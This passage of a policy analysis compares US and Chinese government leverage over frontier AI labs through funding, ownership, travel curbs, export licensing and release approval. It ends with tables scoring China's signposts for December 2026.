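Bloomberg would rather fix the tax code, and he notes that Americans can buy shares once the labs are public, though that is little help to people without savings. Taxes do not fully avoid the conflict of interest. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits, so it has a larger interest in a profitable OpenAI than a 5 percent holding would give it. A shareholding adds a price that moves every day and lets politicians claim credit when it rises. A small stake is a poor way both to share the money and to control the models. A tax seems better for the first and a statute for the second,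 because each can be judged separately.

### What would bring in public money?

A lab's failure would probably not be enough to make the government take it over. In 2026 the administration considered taking over Spirit Airlines, but it could not reach a deal and let the airline close. Travellers could fly with other airlines, and government customers could likewise switch to other models as long as several labs can raise money.

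Trouble at the banks would be harder to ignore. If a large lab stopped paying rent, the owners of its data centers might default on their loans, and lenders might then refuse to finance anyone's chips. The US government could respond by guaranteeing the loans or by renting the unused machines itself. Renting them would be the more important sign, because the government would then have frontier-scale computing at a time when it could hire unemployed researchers.

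The government might also put public money into a lab because it depends on it. The Pentagon can tolerate losing one supplier, as it showed with Anthropic, but it would probably pay to keep the last lab serving its classified networks in business. A foreign bid for a bankrupt lab could also lead to public spending. Washington could block the sale on security grounds, but if no American buyer appeared, it would have to buy the lab itself or let the staff disperse.

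Fear of China would be the least visible trigger for government support. If officials thought American labs were short of money while Chinese labs were catching up, they might offer tax credits, Defense Production Act loans or very large contracts well before any company failed.

Whether any of this gave governments AI capability would depend on the terms. In 2009 the US Treasury rescued General Motors and received about 61 percent of its shares. It mostly left designing and building cars to the company, and sold its last shares in 2013. A government that treated OpenAI the same way would own most of the company for a few years without learning to build frontier AI itself.

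### The readings for funding and ownership

As of December 2026, the United States scores 0 for *collapse of private funding*. Private money is still available in record amounts despite OpenAI's losses, and officials' only response to talk of a backstop was to refuse one. A guarantee for a lab's debts, a federal lease on an abandoned data center, or a canceled share sale followed by talks with the Treasury would be a reason to raise the score.

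*Public ownership* scores 1. The president has proposed stakes in the labs, a senator has introduced a bill to take a 50 percent stake in them, and one lab has reportedly offered 5 percent, but the government has not acquired any shares. The Intel stake does not raise the score because Intel is not a frontier lab. The signpost also requires votes, board seats or a veto, so a gift of 5 percent of a lab on Intel's terms would not raise the score, while a golden share in OpenAI would raise it to 5 even if the government paid only a dollar for it.

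## China's control over its private AI labs

Before 2024, the Chinese government already had several of the powers that American officials improvised in 2026. A high score for China on the six-step scale is therefore evidence of a shift only if its score was lower at the start of 2024.

### Powers older than 2024

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required companies to register public AI services since 15 August 2023. The rule covers services open to people in mainland China that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The company tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which forwards them to Beijing. To pass under guidance from February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, such as requests for help in subverting the state,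 and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. Registration is officially a filing, but it amounts to approval because a company may not launch a service without a filing number. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

Registration does not cover models that a lab uses only internally or offers only abroad. A Chinese lab could keep a very strong model to itself, as Anthropic did with Model 2, without filing anything under this rule.

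The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party cell in any organisation with three or more party members, and since 2006 company law has required firms to let the cells operate. In a private firm, the cell can pass on the party's wishes and report back, but it has no legal right to overrule the managers. There is little public evidence of what any cells at DeepSeek or Moonshot do, so they are a poor basis for claims about who runs those labs.

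The state also holds small stakes with special rights, usually 1 percent of a company's main Chinese subsidiary. In 2021 a state investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of that subsidiary's three directors. Another state investor bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Officials wanted these shares mainly for influence over news and video. ByteDance has since become one of China's largest AI developers, so the state now has a director inside a company that trains leading models.

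State investment funds give officials influence over companies that want their money. China set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014, and cities and provinces run many others. China added the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, with about 60 billion yuan (a little over $8 billion), in January 2025.

The National Security Law of 2015, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, and the Data Security Law of 2021 give officials wide powers over all of these companies. A 2012 law already let officials stop a citizen from leaving the country on national security grounds. Since 2001, China has also kept a list of technologies that companies may not export freely. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave Beijing a veto over any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

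### Researchers who cannot travel freely

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model came close to the best American ones. The first report of new restrictions came two months later. The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (2025) cited three people familiar with the company, who said its executives had forbidden some research staff from travelling abroad freely.

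The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* leaves unclear whether the company or the authorities imposed the limits. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes them to the government in one sentence and to High-Flyer in another. A company protecting its own secrets is not evidence of a shift to the state, so the DeepSeek report is ambiguous by itself.

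Later reports suggest more strongly that the state is involved. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* relayed a Bloomberg report that leading researchers at more private companies had to hand their passports to their employers, on the grounds that they might know state or commercial secrets. Some heard that this was company policy and others that it was government guidance. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed Beijing's permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of another Bloomberg report. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that government agencies had told several specialists this directly.

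All of these accounts depend on anonymous sources, and no published document sets out who needs permission. But two news organisations reported similar restrictions more than a year apart, and nobody seems to have produced evidence against these reports. Such restrictions are probably widespread at the leading labs, though their exact reach is unclear.

A related public rule, in force since 15 September 2026, lets China bar citizens from leaving the country if they break its rules on importing or exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Those who engage in illegal activities abroad may be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, thinks the terms are so vague that outsiders will learn what they mean only from the first cases.

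Travel limits help protect know-how, but they also give ambitious students a good reason to move abroad first if they expect to lose their passports on joining a leading Chinese lab. Bloomberg expected the policy to push some people to make that choice early in their careers.

### Investors who need permission

In the same March 2025 report, two other people told The Information that the government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person. The claim rests on few sources, and the province has not confirmed it.

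The national government went further in 2026. In late April the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and several other agencies told Moonshot, StepFun, ByteDance and other leading AI firms to reject American money unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web. In early June the authorities published broad rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. Officials then discussed limits on who may fund AI start-ups at all, but only one source described that part of the talks to Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

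The United States was already restricting American investment in Chinese AI companies, under rules in effect since January 2025. Because Chinese labs seeking American venture capital face obstacles from both governments, it is hard to say how much money the Chinese restrictions alone have kept out.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

The best-documented case is Manus, because both companies publicly carried out what Beijing ordered. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and does other long tasks for users. It is not a frontier lab and built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so the technology at stake was its software and the skill of its staff.

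Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in 2025, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The move helped it avoid American investment restrictions. Meta bought the company on 29 December for more than $2 billion.

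Chinese officials opened an investigation soon after Meta's $2bn purchase of Manus was announced. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and by mid-June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data created since the sale (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). The state newspaper China Daily called the reversal rare (*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

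Manus's founders were back in charge by September. It was still unclear who would own the company, and Tencent, the Chinese internet group, was under discussion as the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

The order is striking because it applied to a Singaporean company that an American one already owned. Beijing's leverage presumably came from the founders, who are Chinese citizens with ties at home, and from Meta's business with Chinese advertisers, which brought in about $18 billion in 2024. Other founders seem to have noticed, and The Next Web reports that Moonshot and several other start-ups were considering moving their legal homes back to mainland China, partly because officials had signalled that companies registered offshore would find it harder to list their shares in China.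 Two of Reuters' sources and a third person also said that China was investigating whether other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law.

Beijing blocked the sale of Manus, which kept a foreign company from acquiring the firm and its ability to build agents. The government controlled who could own Manus, but blocking the sale did not give it the company or teach it to build agents.

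### Huawei's chips or Nvidia's

Chinese officials want labs to use chips from Huawei and other domestic makers so that American export controls cannot cut off their supply. Most engineers would rather use Nvidia's, which are faster and have much better software.

Official pressure became visible in the summer of 2025. On 31 July the internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American rules. Bloomberg later reported that officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. Reuters reported in November that new data centers with state funding could use only domestic chips, and that those less than 30 percent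 complete had to remove foreign ones. Only the summons was public, but the reports are consistent with each other and with China's published policy of technological self-reliance.

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to R1 on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, but could not complete a successful training run even with the help of a team of Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run finished models, and the launch was delayed.

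In July 2026 a transcript spread online in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, purportedly told investors that Chinese AI still relied on Nvidia chips and lagged behind the United States. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*), but its content fits DeepSeek's experience a year earlier.

### Open weights

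Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, which limits what any government can do afterwards. From June 2026 the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. One reason was the American model Mythos, which officials worried the US government might use against Chinese networks, according to two of Reuters' sources. Officials also now had to consider what others could do with a Chinese model of similar strength. A policy brief on the talks by FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, described a proposal for simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. Legal experts writing in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court had suggested a similar approach in May, including a ban on releasing the most sensitive models.

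The draft rules that followed in October were much milder. On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by the news site 凤凰网, a spokesperson explains that the draft would ban exports of tools for generating malicious code and require a licence to export tools for finding software flaws. 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026) reports a further answer about what the draft would mean for models on the restricted list.

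| What a lab does with a restricted model | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access over the internet, by app, website or programming interface | Not an export |
| Supplies a small version that runs on the customer's own device | Not an export |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |

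The draft also excludes anything already public. From now until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting the technologies on it. On 22 October a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download the same week, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

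This changes little for the labs in the short term, but it gives officials a procedure they lacked. The ministry could stop issuing the licence automatically for the next model that alarms it.

### What the labs still decide

Private founders still appear to choose the research. Fan and Li report that DeepSeek's management told investors it would put fundamental research ahead of quick profits, and that Liang promised at least one group of them that he would keep publishing models openly while pursuing AGI. The state AI fund invested in DeepSeek alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL in a $7 billion round that closed in June 2026. At a valuation of roughly $50 billion, the new investors together hold about an eighth of the company, so the state fund's share is smaller than that. Any special rights the fund received are not public.

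A month later Liang suspended a second round of at least 10 billion yuan, partly because he was annoyed that his remarks had leaked. A founder who can postpone $1.4 billion for such a reason is not desperate for money, and he does not seem to need his investors' approval. (Officials may have been annoyed too, given what the transcript said about Nvidia, but no report connects them with the pause.)

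Chinese labs also raise money from the public. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July DeepSeek was preparing to list. Public shareholders and published accounts make a company harder to run as an arm of the state. But since 2023 Chinese companies have had to file overseas listings with China's securities regulator, which can block them, so a listing also shows that officials did not object.

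China's leading models come from companies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu among the main developers of open models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot, a private start-up, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, and that the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its competitors.

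State-backed institutes were once much closer to the AI frontier. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national governments support, announced Wu Dao 2.0, then among the largest models. Tang Jie, who led the project, had already co-founded the company now called Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who also worked on it, later founded Moonshot. The institute still exists, but private companies now use much of its know-how.

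### Does Beijing hold back?

According to the Cairo Review, American analysts often describe Chinese labs as nationalized in all but name. The U.S. House select committee on China came close to this view in an April 2025 report, whose title called DeepSeek the Chinese Communist Party's "latest tool" for spying and stealing. In this view, Beijing lets the labs stay independent because it is convenient and can end that independence at any time, so outsiders can learn very little about who controls a lab from the fact that it is privately owned.

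There is good evidence that the Chinese government has power over the labs. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that it could stop companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. The Manus case and the travel limits are further evidence of that power. Much less is public about whether officials direct the labs' work. The Cairo Review finds no evidence of deep involvement by Chinese labs in the country's military industry. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, but the evidence behind that claim is not public.

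The Cairo Review argues for a different reading, which it calls "state steering". It says Beijing mostly leaves the labs' ownership alone and steers them through public computing, purchasing, standards and tests, because a lab under orders could lose its best researchers and fall behind. It thinks Beijing would consider harder measures if a vital lab resisted guidance, a model caused a serious incident, war threatened over Taiwan, American labs crossed a dangerous threshold first, or Chinese labs moved too much of their computing offshore. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licences and compulsory access to models. Chinese companies have made a similar argument, warning regulators that stricter export controls would slow innovation and drive away foreign users, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

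Leniency over open weights does not prove that officials accept this argument, because they have other reasons to like open models. Webster lists several. Open models put Chinese technology into foreign products, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut expensive American rivals. Labs that are short of chips can let users run the models on their own hardware. He also doubts that the party fears open models at home, because people who used one to organise would still need closely watched networks. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against security, and that a model that made cyberattacks on China much easier might well change its mind.

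The chip dispute is a better test because officials wanted something that would slow a lab down. DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips, failed, and returned to Nvidia's, and the state fund later wanted to invest in the company. If the Financial Times report is correct, Beijing let performance take priority over obedience. The government has been stricter about data centers it funds, where strictness does less damage to the best private labs.

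The first reading seems right about Beijing's power to block things such as sales, travel and releases, but the second better describes what it does with the research itself. Under both readings, the Chinese government has no frontier model that it built itself.

### China's readings in December 2026

| Signpost | Start of 2024 | December 2026 | Basis for the later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-directed training runs | 0 | 0 | State institutes and telecom companies train models, but no frontier-scale run is publicly known |
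| State-held data centers | 5 | 5 | State telecom companies own large sites; whether one could host a frontier run is unclear |
| Requisitioned compute | 0 | 0 | Officials influence which chips labs buy, but are not known to have taken any |
| Control of weights | 0 | 1 | Draft export licences |
| Approval of releases | 4 | 4 | Registration of public services since August 2023 |
| Clearance rules for staff | 0 | 3 | Some executives and relatives need permission to travel |
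| Public ownership | 5 | 5 | A board seat at ByteDance since 2021; the state fund's stake in DeepSeek is new |
| Collapse of private funding | 0 | 0 | DeepSeek's $7 billion round |

The highest scores, for *approval of releases* and *public ownership*, were already high when the period began and have not changed. An observer who first looked at China in 2026 could easily mistake them for signs of a recent takeover. The ownership score is also based on one seat on one subsidiary's board, which is far less than owning a lab.

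The *staff* score rose the most, but it also needs the most caution. The signpost is about who may work on frontier training, and no known Chinese rule governs that. Officials do decide whether some of the people who do this work may leave the country, but on a strict reading the score would still be 0.

*Control of weights* would rise to 4 if the ministry adopts its draft. Registration is already a standing rule, but so far it seems only to require informing officials, without giving them a stated power to refuse.

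According to the Cairo Review, China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 provides for government purchases of computing and for national monitoring and dispatch, meaning a system that sends work to whichever data centers have room. This may matter for *requisitioned compute*, because a government that can see and schedule the country's computing would find it much easier to put its own work first.

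### Chinese and American methods

The American and Chinese governments have become more alike in how they treat staff, exports and releases, though they often take opposite approaches to the same problem. Washington considered blocking foreigners' access to American models, and blocked their access to two models for 18 days in June. Beijing tries to keep its own researchers and their knowledge inside China.

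The June export order against Anthropic covered foreigners who only sent prompts, while China's draft export rule does not restrict such use and focuses on transfers of the technology itself. The draft is narrower and easier to comply with, since a lab does not need to know every user's nationality. Both governments worry mainly about hacking.

China has a binding rule on AI releases that grew out of censorship, while the United States has a voluntary review that grew out of cybersecurity. A chatbot could pass the Chinese test by avoiding forbidden political topics and still be an excellent hacking tool, and the American review might miss nearly everything the Chinese test covers.

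The largest difference from the United States is the ability to challenge the government in court. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won most of its case in California and lost in Washington, and the government had to justify its actions in both courts. Neither Meta nor Manus is known to have challenged Beijing's order in court. If the planning agency acted under China's foreign investment law, as seems likely, they could not have, because that law makes security review decisions final. Researchers whose employers hold their passports also have no obvious decision to appeal.

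China has been less open than the United States about some measures and more open about others. Americans could read Lutnick's letter within days, and members of Congress demanded answers about it, while most of what is known about China's travel limits comes from anonymous sources. But China published its draft export list, invited comments and answered questions about it, whereas the White House has still not published its framework for reviewing models.

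The Chinese state has a director on the board of ByteDance's main subsidiary and owns shares in DeepSeek through a national fund. The American government owns no part of a frontier lab. If it accepted 5 percent of OpenAI on the terms it agreed with Intel, it would have no board seat, and so less say in OpenAI than China has in ByteDance's subsidiary with a 1 percent stake.
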